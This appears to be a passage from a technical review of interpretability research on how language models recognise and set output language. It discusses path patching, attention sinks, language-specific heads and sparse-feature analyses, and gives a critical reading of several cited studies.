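With the same prompt in all four places, this is the ordinary network. To test the claim that the route through both layers doesn't matter, the researcher puts the corrupted prompt in $x_3$ and the clean prompt in the other three. The score for an explanation is

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with only the listed routes clean}}{\text{average change with every route corrupted}}$$

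Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried path patching on induction heads, which continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, such a head raises the score of "athan". In a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs, the standard account of how these heads work explained only 28.2% of their effect. Adding routes from more tokens and heads raised the share explained to 73.5%. The standard account included the right heads but left out many of the connections they relied on.

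Even a score near 100% only shows that the listed routes are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among identical voters, where the votes of any group that contains a majority are enough to predict the result perfectly. A French paragraph contains dozens of clues to its language. If several heads each carry enough of them to identify the language, an explanation could leave some of those heads out and still score well.

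### Building synthetic probe inputs for language

Ordinary French and English texts differ in topic, length and vocabulary as well as language, so patching between them would reflect all of these differences. A synthetic probe input is an artificial prompt in which little changes apart from the property under study. Token positions must also match between the two prompts being compared, because the method replaces a head's output position by position. Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that were one token long. Merullo and colleagues made 1,000 pairs of prompts in which both prompts had the same length and differed only in which object the question was about.

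For language, an obvious choice is a translated pair such as the two antonym prompts above, which changes the language but keeps the meaning and word order fixed. The specific words change too, so a head that responds to *contraire* would look like one that responds to French. Repeating the test with many sentences makes this confusion less likely. The researcher also has to check that the token counts match, since a tokenizer may split *contraire* and keep "opposite" whole. Discarding every word that splits leaves mostly short, common words, and a model may not recognise a language from these in the way it usually does.

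Researchers can't always build the comparable prompt pairs that path patching needs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same but Different*, compared how models handle English and Chinese. English marks the past tense on the verb ("walk" and "walked") and Chinese doesn't, so they couldn't build such pairs. They instead used a method that estimates each head's contribution from a single prompt, although it tends to find larger and less specific circuits.

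Swapping the language label, as in *English: "cloud" - Français: "* and *English: "cloud" - Deutsch: "*, changes the output language but keeps the word to translate the same. If the prompt begins with worked examples in French, changing only the final label creates a conflict with the examples, and changing the examples too alters many more tokens. The two labels may also differ in length. A head that responds to the name of a language may do nothing when the model has to infer the language from running text.

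Nonsense words would keep the model from relying much on vocabulary it knows. A researcher could give it invented words spelled like French, such as *vouchelier brandoisait*, or like English, such as *thrushwold skettling*, and measure whether it prefers *et* or "and" next. But the tokenizer would cut these words into pieces that also occur in real French or English words, and counting familiar pieces might be enough to identify the language. Shuffling the pieces would show whether their order matters. The model might also treat the words as names or typing errors.

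Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. The heads they had linked to the previous token or to repetition still played those roles, which suggests that the roles didn't depend on the original sentences.

The smallest change is a single foreign word in a neutral frame, for example *1. chaud 2.* against *1. hot 2.*, with the model's preference for a French or English word as the measure. Only one token differs, so if a patch removes the clue to the language, no other word can supply it. The frame may not be neutral, however, if the model has mostly seen numbered lists in English. The two words also differ in frequency and spelling, so one pair is weak evidence that a head responds to language. Showing that would require the head to respond in the same way to many unrelated French words, excluding those such as *grand* and *son* that are also English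 words.

### The corrupted prompt sets the question

Path patching can only find parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" traces the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark. Only the comparison with Italian would reveal a head that recognises English, because the Louvre prompt is also in English.

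The choice of a second language also makes a difference:

| Contrast | What differs | Heads that could appear |
|---|---|---|
| French and English | The language, including whether it is English | Heads specific to French, and heads that only separate English from other languages |
| French and Spanish | Which of two related languages it is | Heads that distinguish the two |
| French and random tokens | Language, grammar and meaning | Also heads that join word pieces or follow grammar in any language |

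For example, a head that only signals "not English" could have a large effect in the first row and none in the second.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues demonstrated a similar effect with numbers. They gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model usually completes with another number. Then they changed the input to individual heads, either by adding random noise or by using a prompt with a different number. The table shows how likely the model was to write a number:

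| Heads changed | Noise | Different number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| One head in layer 6 of 12 (50%) | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| One head in layer 7 of 12 (58%) | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

The two heads probably help the model recognise that it has just read a number. Noise disrupts this, but another number doesn't, so the heads appear only in the experiment that uses noise. Similarly, patching from Spanish would miss a head that recognises ordinary text in a Romance language, while patching from random tokens might reveal it.

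Noise can also push a model into states that never occur on real text. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) suggests that this may make some results unreliable, and recommends replacing tokens with other tokens instead.

For translation, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, corrupted the same prompts in two ways. They replaced the example translations either with correct translations into a mixture of other languages, which removed the cue to the output language, or with unrelated sentences in the right language, which removed the link in meaning. They then restored one head at a time to its average output on clean prompts. (This was activation patching, so it didn't separate direct from indirect effects.)

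In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads for the two corruptions had a Jaccard index of 0.13 (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either), so about 23% of the heads on each list were also on the other. Two random lists would share about 5%, so the overlap is small but well above chance.

Changing the language may matter less. When *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) patched heads towards French, German, Italian and Spanish, many of the same heads had large effects for all four. But these languages all use the Latin alphabet, and the overlap might be smaller with Chinese or Arabic.

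Zhang, Yu and colleagues applied path patching to the name task separately in English and in Chinese, and found almost the same heads in BLOOM-560M for both languages. Each clean prompt and its corrupted version were in the same language, so the experiment found heads that choose the right name and wasn't designed to find heads that identify Chinese.

### The cost of exact patching

Testing every connection takes many runs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of connections in GPT-2 small at about 10,000, each of which needs its own forward pass for every pair of prompts. Edge attribution patching estimates all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in the sender's output by the slope of the logit difference with respect to the receiver's input:

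$$\text{estimated effect} = \left(a_s^{\text{corr}} - a_s^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial x_r}$$

This estimate treats the model as if it responded linearly, as LAHIS does when it scores language heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that the estimate fails where the slope is close to zero, since the score is then small however much the connection matters. Averaging the slope over several points between the two prompts helps but requires more passes. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to the non-linear response of later layers, which suggests particular caution with early heads, since they have the most layers after them. Zhang and Wang propose screening all the parts with a method that needs little computation, then applying a more demanding correction only where the estimate looks unreliable. The errors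 are often concentrated in a few components. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error, so measuring those four exactly would remove most of it.

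## Which attention heads carry the language signal

Path patching works backwards from the output, so it makes sense to start with the heads that act last. Gandikota and colleagues looked for heads that set the language of the answer in Qwen3-VL-8B, using the same questions about coloured shapes in four languages. The model has 1,152 heads, 32 in each of its 36 layers.

### Sixteen heads in the second half of the model

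The search used pairs of runs that differed in both the language and the image. Suppose the source run asks in French about a star, and the target run asks in English about a circle. Unpatched, they would answer *étoile* and "circle". The researchers copied one head's output from the source run into the target run and measured how much the score of *cercle* rose. Neither run would normally produce this word, so a head that raises its score changes the language of the answer without changing the shape it names.

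The 16 heads with the largest effects were in layers 19–35, counting from 0 (53–97% of the model's depth). A search on a second task, with drawings of sixteen different objects, selected 10 of the same heads, including the two strongest. The researchers then patched all 16 heads together on new images. This table gives the share of answers that switched to the source's language but still named what was in the target's image:

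| Change to the target run | Coloured shapes | Drawn objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads patched | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Language heads patched | 95.3% | 87.6% |
| Same, other heads in layers 33–35 held fixed | 91.3% | 79.7% |
| Same, MLPs in layers 28–32 held fixed | 10.7% | 4.4% |
| Same, MLPs in layers 33–35 held fixed | 0.9% | 5.0% |

In the last three rows, the parts "held fixed" kept their outputs from the unpatched target run, as in path patching. Fixing the other heads in the last three layers (92–97% of depth) changed the effect little, while fixing the late MLPs blocked almost all of it. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that the late MLPs produce the word, using the language information from the heads.

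Two details limit this conclusion. A fixed MLP still adds whatever it added in the target run, which probably includes support for "circle", so the model could still predict the old word even if the heads had some direct influence on the output. Heads in layers 20–32 could also still change, so some of the 16 heads may act through other heads in those layers.

Another experiment supports the role of the late layers. While the model was answering in German, French or Chinese, the researchers added the direction that stands for a new English noun in the model's vocabulary to the residual stream at layer 26 (72%). On the coloured-shape task, the model produced that noun in the question's language 74.6% of the time. When they added the direction after the language heads had acted, the model mostly gave the English word.

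### Language without content

A separate group of 32 heads, in layers 19–34 (53–94% of the model's depth), retrieved the shape from the image. Patching these heads changed the shape in 82.0% of answers and never changed the language. Patching the language heads changed the language instead of the shape. When the researchers decoded the combined output of the 32 shape heads into words, the top word was always English or Chinese, even when the question was in German or French.

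Which heads retrieve the content depends on the task. With drawn objects, the same 32 heads changed the answer in only 9.8% of cases. A new search found 32 heads that changed it in 86.1% of cases, again without ever changing the language.

The language heads' output is simple enough that a single vector can often replace it. The researchers took the heads' average combined output under another language, subtracted their average under English, and added the difference at layer 24 (67%). On coloured shapes, this switched English answers to French or Chinese every time and to German 75% of the time. On drawn objects, the switch to Chinese still worked every time, but the switch to French worked only 15% of the time and the switch to German 36%. Object names are often several tokens long, which may make the switch harder to sustain.

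The separation of language from content was much weaker in a smaller model. In the 2-billion-parameter version, which has 28 layers, patching the 16 best heads changed the language but kept the content in 23.7% of cases. In 55.7%, the model copied the source's word, so these heads carried content as well. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the figures were 93.0% and 2.6%. The heads were selected separately for each model, but all three models belong to one family, so it is too early to say that language heads generally become more specialised as models get larger.

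### Why zeroing the heads leaves Chinese answers in Chinese

The 16 heads can set the output language, but the model can still answer in Chinese without them. When the researchers zeroed them, 99.6% of German answers and 88.4% of French ones changed to English, while the Chinese ones stayed in Chinese. Setting the heads to their average output on English questions changed every answer to English, including the Chinese ones. Zeroing only removes the heads' contribution, while the English average adds a signal for English, which can apparently outweigh whatever else makes the model answer in Chinese.

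The fall-back to English fits the finding in *Language Defaults Before Content* that middle layers contain a default signal for English. But Chinese answers don't fall back to English when the 16 heads are zeroed, which needs explaining. With those heads zeroed, the researchers searched for others that kept the answer in Chinese, and no single one had a large effect. Zeroing the top 64 along with the original 16 turned 90% of the Chinese answers into English. Neither zeroing the original 16 with 64 random heads nor zeroing the top 64 alone turned any Chinese answers into English.

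The 64 extra heads and the late MLPs appear to use the early signal for Chinese that the last token contains by layer 8 (22%). The first of the 16 heads acts at layer 19, so other heads in the first few layers must have moved this signal there from the words of the question. The early signal is weaker for French, and the researchers couldn't detect one for German.

But the late heads don't seem to depend on this early signal. Overwriting it at layer 8 while leaving the heads intact didn't change the language of German, French or Chinese answers, so the information must have arrived again from other positions in later layers. The 16 heads may copy it directly from the question, or heads between layers 8 and 19 may copy it to the last token first.

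The next step would be to treat the 16 heads as receivers and trace where their input comes from. Gandikota and colleagues did this for the heads that carry a shape's location to the last token, altering the information those heads read from one earlier token at a time. Altered information from the word naming the shape changed the answer in 47.3% of cases, from the question mark after it in 9.9%, and from any other token in at most 0.2%. The same experiment with the language heads could show whether they rely on a few words, such as "what" or *quelle*, or on the whole question.

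These late heads are consistent with the finding that the heads most important for each language are mostly in lower layers, because the score Liu and colleagues used to find those heads also picks out heads that help with a language in other ways. The early transfer may also be spread over many heads, as it is for the artificial language cue in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), where no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect.

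Chinese may have a second source partly because of its script. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a similar divide on maths problems in a model trained on a poorly chosen, mostly English mixture of texts. Compared with a better mixture, scores fell by 61 points in French, 48 in German and 44 in Spanish, but by only 22 in Chinese, 14 in Russian and 7 in Japanese. The paper suggests that the model slips into English-like output more easily in languages that share an alphabet and many words with English, though it stresses that the data don't establish this.

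In Qwen3-VL-8B, the explanation could equally be that Chinese is one of the two languages in which the content heads' output is easiest to read. Chinese was also the only language in the experiment with a non-Latin script, so repeating the experiment with Russian or Japanese would help separate the effect of script from anything specific to Chinese.

### The same task in English and Chinese

Heads that matter for a language task may also do more general work, as *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) shows for translation. It ranked heads by their effect on translation and replaced the outputs of the top 10 with their averages over translation prompts. Translation scores fell in all eight target languages, by about twice as much as when random heads were replaced. But the models also got worse at telling acceptable from unacceptable sentence completions and at answering multiple-choice questions,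 neither of which required translation.

Zhang and colleagues gave BLOOM-560M the same task in English and Chinese and compared the attention heads it used in each language. The task was the name task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. BLOOM-560M gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 100% of the time in English and 95% in Chinese.

To compare the heads, they estimated how much each one contributed to the residual stream on 50 prompts per language and counted how often its contribution passed a threshold. The counts for English and Chinese correlated at 0.72. As a control, they compared the name task in English with a past-tense task, also in English, and the counts correlated at 0.48. So head activity was more similar between the two languages than between the two tasks. With only one control task, the size of the gap may depend on the choice of task,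 and the heads common to all three sets could be ones that matter for almost any text.

Path patching confirmed that nearly the same heads in both languages detected the repeated name, reduced attention to it and copied the other name to the output.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two single-language models with the same architecture, using GPT-2 small as the English-only model and CPM-distilled as the Chinese-only one. Both went through the same main steps, although neither had been trained to handle the other's language. This is even clearer evidence that the circuit doesn't serve to recognise languages, because it developed in models that had no need to tell the two apart.

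The models suppressed wrong answers differently. GPT-2 had heads that lowered the scores of names, using information from the heads that reduce attention to the repeated name. CPM had a head that lowered the score of the repeated name, using information directly from the heads that detect repetition. This difference could come from the language, the training texts or chance variation between training runs. CPM was also worse at the task. Its top prediction was the right name 57.5% of the time, compared with 97.5% for GPT-2.

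### A head that is active only in English

The past-tense task did reveal a part of the model that works mainly in one language. The prompts had the form "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which should continue with "walked". In the Chinese version, the correct continuation is the same verb, unchanged.

In Qwen2-0.5B, which has 24 layers, a head in layer 21 (88% depth) copied the verb in both languages. A head in layer 19 (79%) promoted past-tense forms and was frequently active only in English. The MLPs also helped produce the English ending. The model therefore used many of the same components in both languages, plus a few others when it had to change the verb.

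Zhang and colleagues used 62 verbs, and the expected word was the model's top prediction for 58% of the English prompts but only 26% of the Chinese ones. The Chinese circuit was therefore found using prompts for which the model usually ranked another continuation first, so a head's absence from that circuit is weaker evidence than it would be if the model did equally well on both versions.

The past-tense head's activity depends on the language, but this doesn't show that the head detects English. It could respond to a signal from earlier layers that the text is English, or to the word "walk" itself, which has a past-tense form to promote. Putting an English verb in the Chinese sentence would help distinguish these explanations. If the head still became active, the verb would be enough, and if not, the language of the surrounding words would matter.

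The name and tense experiments were about processing within a single language, and Gandikota and colleagues' search didn't identify any early head that carries the language signal.

### The claim that the first token sets the language

According to a machine-generated summary, *First-Token Broadcasters* (2026) reports that some heads in GPT-2 spread information about the first token's language to later positions, and that one of them, L6H1 (head 1 in layer 6), accounts for 32% of the errors the model makes when the language switches.

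Layer 6 is halfway through GPT-2 small's 12 layers, so L6H1 wouldn't be an early head in that model. The summary also describes the mechanism as "neither distributed nor robust", which seems inconsistent with the paper's subtitle, *Mechanistic Origins of Language Identity and Distributed Robustness in Transformers*. The 32% figure is weak evidence until the prompts, patching method and controls behind it are clear.

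The general idea is still worth testing because such a mechanism is possible. If a text begins with *Bonjour*, a head could copy something from that token to every later position, and later layers could use it to guess the language with little computation. But the first token can only attend to itself, so its vector can never include information from the rest of the text. If the text begins with a number, a name or a quotation mark, that vector would carry little information about the language. If the text changes language halfway through, the copied information would be wrong after the change.

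GPT-2 small is also an odd choice for studying how a model distinguishes between languages, since Zhang and colleagues treated it as an English-only model. A head that responds to French text might just be responding to unfamiliar text.

Two results suggest that in other models the first token isn't the main source of the language signal. *OLA* found that models were more likely to reply in the language of the prompt's last word, which is hard to explain if the first word determines the reply language. In chat models such as Qwen3-VL-8B, every prompt normally opens with the same formatting marker, whatever the language of the question, so the early Chinese signal at the last token must have come from later words.

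For unintended switches, *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* also points to small groups of neurons rather than to a single head.

### Why heads look at the first token anyway

A head that puts most of its attention on the first token may not be using information from that token. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier word is relevant. In that case, many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

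Suppose a head gives the first token a matching score of 6 and each of 50 later tokens a score of 0. After the softmax, the first token receives $e^6/(e^6 + 50)$, or 89% of the attention. If the head responds to one of the later tokens and gives it a score of 8, that token gets 87% and the first token drops to 12%. On most texts this head would seem to specialize in the first token, although its function is to attend to tokens like the one that scored 8.

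Khalil, in *The Singular Anchor*, compared GPT-2, Llama and Mistral on five categories of text and found that in all three, the first token attracted far more attention than the tokens just after it. In GPT-2, this attention sink depends little on what the first token is. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, trace it to a constant term in the heads' queries, the way the first layer's MLP transforms position information, and the structure of the keys. They confirmed this on ordinary text, mathematics and code. Strong attention from L6H1 to the first token is therefore not enough to show that the head reads a language there.

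Attention can also be misleading in a model that receives its languages explicitly. NLLB-200 is a translation model from Meta whose input includes a tag for the language of the source sentence. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, measured how the part of the model that writes the translation distributes its attention over the source sentence. For 1,000 English sentences translated into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo, they give these shares:

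| Part of the source | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| Special tokens, mainly the end-of-sentence marker | 78–87% |
| Ordinary words and word pieces | 9–17% |
| Punctuation | 2.5–3.4% |
| Language tags | 1.5–2.0% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Mutisya and Mugane put the language tag's share of attention at 40–45%, which contradicts these measurements. In the measurements, the token that names the language gets very little attention, and a marker that is the same in every sentence gets most of it. The model also receives a tag for the output language, but that tag is part of the translation, so attention to the source sentence can't show how much the model relies on it.

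They suggest removing special tokens, punctuation and tags from the analysis and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1, which makes word alignment patterns easier to see. This would be a mistake in a study of language identity because it would discard the language tag along with the attention sink.

### When a sink does carry information

A head's effect on the model depends on what it copies as well as where it attends. The output of a head at position $i$ is

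$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} W x_j$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $W$ combines the matrices that determine what the head copies. If nearly all the attention goes to the first token, $o_i$ is close to $W x_0$ at every later position. Such a head really does broadcast the first token's vector. Whether the broadcast contains anything about language depends on whether $x_0$ differs between texts in different languages.

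In many models, an attention head can't get the language of a text from the first position, because the software adds a fixed token to the start of every text. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, ran eight different prompts through two such models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. At each layer they measured, the vector at the first position was exactly the same for all eight prompts.

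Qwen-2.5-3B has no fixed starting token, so its first token is the first piece of the text. Ruscio and colleagues gave it 300 prompts that differed only in that token and recorded the attention heads' output at position 64. For two heads in layer 5 of 36, the identity of the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the output's main direction of variation. Both heads placed almost all their attention on the first token.

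These are the best candidates so far for early heads that broadcast the first token. But the experiment tested for the token's identity, not its language. If the heads' output is different for each word, and the outputs for French words have nothing particular in common, later layers would have to map each word to its language separately. The experiment also didn't test whether later layers use the output.

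Ruscio and colleagues argue that sinks hold no content, partly because a classifier couldn't identify a text's topic from the positions that received the most attention. In layer 5 of Qwen-2.5-3B, its accuracy was 22%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four topics. This result doesn't rule out that sinks hold information about language, because a first word such as *Le* or *Der* is a strong clue to an article's language, even though it often doesn't indicate whether the topic is sport or science.

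Shifting the fixed starting token to position 8 moved the attention sink there. At least one head then put an average of 92% of its attention on that position in Llama-3.2-1B, and 94% in Mistral-7B. Replacing the starting token with a random uncommon word largely prevented a sink from forming at the first position in Llama and weakened it in Mistral. In these models, the sink therefore depends more on a particular token than on the position.

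### Separating a language broadcast from a sink

To test whether a head broadcasts the language of the first token, a researcher could change that language and keep the rest of the prompt the same. The rest should favour neither language, because a long English passage would outweigh one French word at the start. For example, the prompts *chaud, 4, 7, 2, 9,* and *hot, 4, 7, 2, 9,* differ only in the first word.

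To test whether a head carries the language signal, a researcher would copy its output at the later positions from a run on French text into a run on English text, then measure how much the model's preference for French words over English ones changes. Attention weights alone wouldn't show this, since an attention sink would receive high attention in both runs.

The head might still pass on only the identity of the word, not its language. Replacing *chaud* with unrelated French words, such as *vert* or *lourd*, would help to rule this out, since a head that carries language should push the output in a similar direction for all of them.

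The last step is to move the cue, as in *4, 7, 2, chaud, 9,* and *4, 7, 2, hot, 9,*. The possible explanations then predict different results:

| What the head does | English first word becomes French | One French first word replaces another | Same change of language at a later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the first token only as a sink | No change | No change | No change |
| Passes on the first token's identity | Output changes | Output changes about as much | Little change |
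| Broadcasts the first token's language | Output moves towards French | Little change | Little change |
| Reads language wherever it occurs | Output moves towards French | Little change | Output moves towards French |

Random heads from the same layer would provide a baseline. Testing several cue positions would be better than testing one, since a head might somewhat favor early words without being limited to the first. In models with a fixed starting token, the first real word is in the second position. Removing the starting token would put that word first but could also disturb the model, so the test would need runs with and without it.

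Qwen-2.5-3B would be a good model to start with. It has no fixed starting token outside chat prompts, and two attention heads well within the first quarter of its layers are already known to produce output that depends on the first token.

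## Mapping language with sparse features

Even when patching shows that a head passes on the language signal, the head's output is a vector of unlabeled numbers. It might represent "this text is French", or a mixture of French spelling, an opening quotation mark and the idea of size. Single neurons are also hard to interpret, partly because models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons. Sparse-feature methods express such vectors as combinations of a few directions that a person can name and link together.

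### From vectors to features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild an activation vector $h$ from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

$$a_f = \sigma(w_f \cdot h + b_f), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_f a_f d_f + b$$

Each direction $d_f$ is a feature, $a_f$ is its activation, and $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. *Language Defaults Before Content* used an autoencoder for Gemma 3 4B with about 262,000 features. Each vector it encodes has 2,560 numbers, and only about 100 to 150 features are active on any one vector. To name a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most.

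A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the MLP's neurons and describe a computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads the residual stream at one layer can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\ell'}$$

Here $z_\ell$ holds the activations of the features at layer $\ell$, and $W^{\ell \to \ell'}$ holds the directions they write at layer $\ell'$. A French feature that matters over ten layers can then appear once instead of as ten similar features. However, this design makes the transcoder large. For a 12-layer model with 178 million parameters, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* uses a transcoder with about 1.5 billion parameters.

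An attribution graph links the features that were active on one prompt. Researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder, add back whatever it gets wrong as "error nodes", and freeze the attention weights at their values from the real run. They also freeze the normalisation steps. The direct effect of a feature $u$ on a later feature $v$ is then linear:

$$a_{u \to v} = \sum_s f_u^{(s)} \cdot J_s\, g_v$$

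where $f_u^{(s)}$ is what $u$ writes at layer $s$, $g_v$ is the direction that $v$ reads, and $J_s$ describes how the signal travels between them. The purpose is to follow a chain of named steps from the prompt to the predicted word. Researchers prune the weaker nodes and edges, then group similar features by hand.

### A graph for the French antonym sentence

Lindsey and colleagues built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features. For the prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, the graph ends at *grand*.

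In the French sentence, early features at *contraire* combine the pieces of the word and activate features for the idea of an opposite, which respond in many languages. Other early features at *petit* represent small size. At the final quotation mark, some features in the first few layers respond to an opening quotation mark in French, and others respond to the beginning of a French document.

In the middle layers, features for antonyms become active at the final quotation mark. They help turn "small" into "large" by activating features that promote words for "large" in several languages. In parallel, the French quotation-mark features activate features that promote "large" specifically in French, and these raise the score of *grand*. So in the simplified graph, the route for language has only one step between the early feature and the output word.

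The full graph is messier and suggests that other words also help indicate the language. The English and Chinese versions of the sentence have similar graphs. Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to survive pruning in all three graphs.

### Swapping the operation, the word and the language

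Attribution graphs describe the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them by suppressing groups of features in Claude itself and activating others:

| Change | Where | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym to synonym | Last token, middle layers | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| "Small" to "hot" | The word itself, early features | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
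| One language to another | Last token, first few layers | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The synonym and "hot" features that the researchers took from English prompts also worked in French and Chinese. This is good evidence that the model represents the operation and the word in a form that doesn't depend on the input language. However, the synonym features had to be much stronger than normal to change the answer. The researchers set them to six times their natural activation, and the answer changed once they reached about four times that level in all three languages.

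The language swap seems to conflict with the patching experiments, in which replacing an early vector at the last token didn't change the output language. The antonym sentence is in one language and a translation prompt mixes two, but that difference doesn't seem to explain the conflict. Gandikota and colleagues' questions were also in one language, and an early patch alone didn't change those answers either.

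Swapping features also intervenes on the model differently from patching an early layer. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and Lindsey and colleagues keep its changed contribution fixed up to a chosen layer. Swapping "early" features can therefore change what the MLPs add at several layers, whereas an early patch replaces one vector and lets every later layer recompute from the old prompt. The swap is strong evidence that these features can control the output language, but weaker evidence that the first few layers determine it.

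English also has a special role in these graphs. The multilingual features for "large" have stronger direct effects on the English words than on their equivalents in other languages, which depend more on features that promote a word in a single language. The English quotation-mark features have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the English features for "large". They mainly suppress features that would otherwise make English words less likely and words in other languages more likely. This fits the idea that English is the default output, even though most of this model's middle-layer features are not tied to English.

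To check whether languages share features beyond a few sentences, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to a language, while those in the middle overlapped more across languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets. The graphs are harder to generalise from, because they gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

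### Models trained on different mixtures of languages

If shared features exist only because English dominates the training data, they should weaken or disappear in a model trained on less English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations* trained four 12-layer models on texts that were 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% English, with the rest split evenly among French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and a fifth on only those four languages, in equal parts. The study's tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of all five languages, so differences between the mixtures couldn't come from the tokenizer. The study also trained smaller, four-layer models and used Llama-3.2-1B for comparison.

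It scored each feature by the entropy of its activity across languages, much as LAPE does for neurons, so features specific to one language score low. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The model without English had the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5–6, counting from 0 (50–58% of depth). The 4-layer models didn't, so the pattern may need a minimum depth.

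This is fairly direct evidence that shared features don't depend on English. It is weaker evidence about whether a model trained on English favours it, since a feature can be active in every language and still promote English words most. The study tested this separately by comparing features' output directions with the correct word in the prompt's language and with its English equivalent. It found no systematic bias towards English, even in the model whose training data was 90% English. This differs from the result for Claude, though the models in the study are far smaller than Claude.

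The low scores in early layers can't show that these layers contain features for the input language, because a feature for one French word scores as low as a feature for French in general. In layer 0, and to a lesser extent in layers 1 and 2, most features respond to a single token. These three layers make up the first quarter of the model.

The study found early features that indicated the output language in specific contexts, such as after the opening quotation mark in an antonym sentence, but they didn't appear consistently in other prompts. The clear early language features in Claude may therefore be partly due to the choice of sentence.

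In the last layers, a few features are active on 50–100% of the tokens in one language. Some of them become more active towards the end of a sequence, as would be expected if evidence about the language accumulated word by word. When English is the dominant language, it has fewer such features, which again fits the idea that English is a default that needs less active support.

According to the study, these late features read language identity linearly from early features and token embeddings. Suppose a late French feature becomes active when its input exceeds 3, and these invented contributions reach it:

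| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Early feature for a French opening quotation mark | 2.0 |
| Embedding of *contraire* | 1.4 |
| Embedding of *Le* | 0.9 |
| Embedding of *est* | 0.6 |
| Total | 4.9 |

Without the early feature, the total would be 2.9 and the French feature would stay inactive. The sum resembles the one in UniLID, where each token adds evidence. But every edge in an attribution graph is linear because the method freezes the nonlinear parts. The finding is informative only in showing that strong edges run from the beginning of the model to its end, so the middle layers don't need to identify the language again.

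To test the late features, the researchers set those for one language to zero and added those for another, using activations from a translated prompt. This substantially raised the rank of the right word in the new language, but getting the model to predict that word usually required changing other features too or searching for the right strength. The study doesn't give a success rate, so its claim that such interventions "reliably shift" the output language is stronger than its evidence. The late features clearly influence the output language, but they don't seem to control it alone.

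Another of the study's results can't be correct as described. A feature counts as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. The study reports that 77–84% of the features specific to other languages are also specific to English. Since each sequence has only one language, a feature could qualify for two languages only if exactly half of its sequences were in each. Either the definition or the percentages must be wrong, so the overlap is poor evidence that languages converge on English.

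The researchers also fine-tuned a model separately on Arabic, German and Chinese and looked at which features changed. Features in the last layers changed most, while those in layer 0 barely changed. In layer 11, the last of the 12, the changed features raised the probability of the fine-tuning language. So improving the model in a weak language seems to have depended more on producing the language than on recognising it, at least in this small model.

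### A switch to English that a few features don't reproduce

Sparse features are less successful at explaining the mid-layer switch to English in Gemma 3 4B, which researchers could produce by copying one vector or by adding a single direction. *Language Defaults Before Content* measured how much of that direction its autoencoder's features could account for. If $r$ is the average vector of the good runs minus that of the bad ones, and the columns of $X_k$ are the directions of the $k$ highest-ranked features, the share is

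$$R_k^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_\beta \lVert r - X_k\beta \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means that some combination of the features gives exactly $r$. With 50 features, the results were:

| Contrast | Layer of 34 | Depth | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and another language | 13 | 38% | 0.80 |
| English and another language | 15 | 44% | 0.48 |
| English and another language | 16 | 47% | 0.54 |
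| English and another language | 17 | 50% | 0.76 |
| Two related languages | 24–25 | 71–74% | 0.91–0.95 |

The share is lowest at the layers where the switch to English takes effect, and using 100 features at layer 15 only raised it to 0.54. Even there, the features account for a good deal, since fifty random directions would capture about 0.02. The share also varied widely between language pairs.

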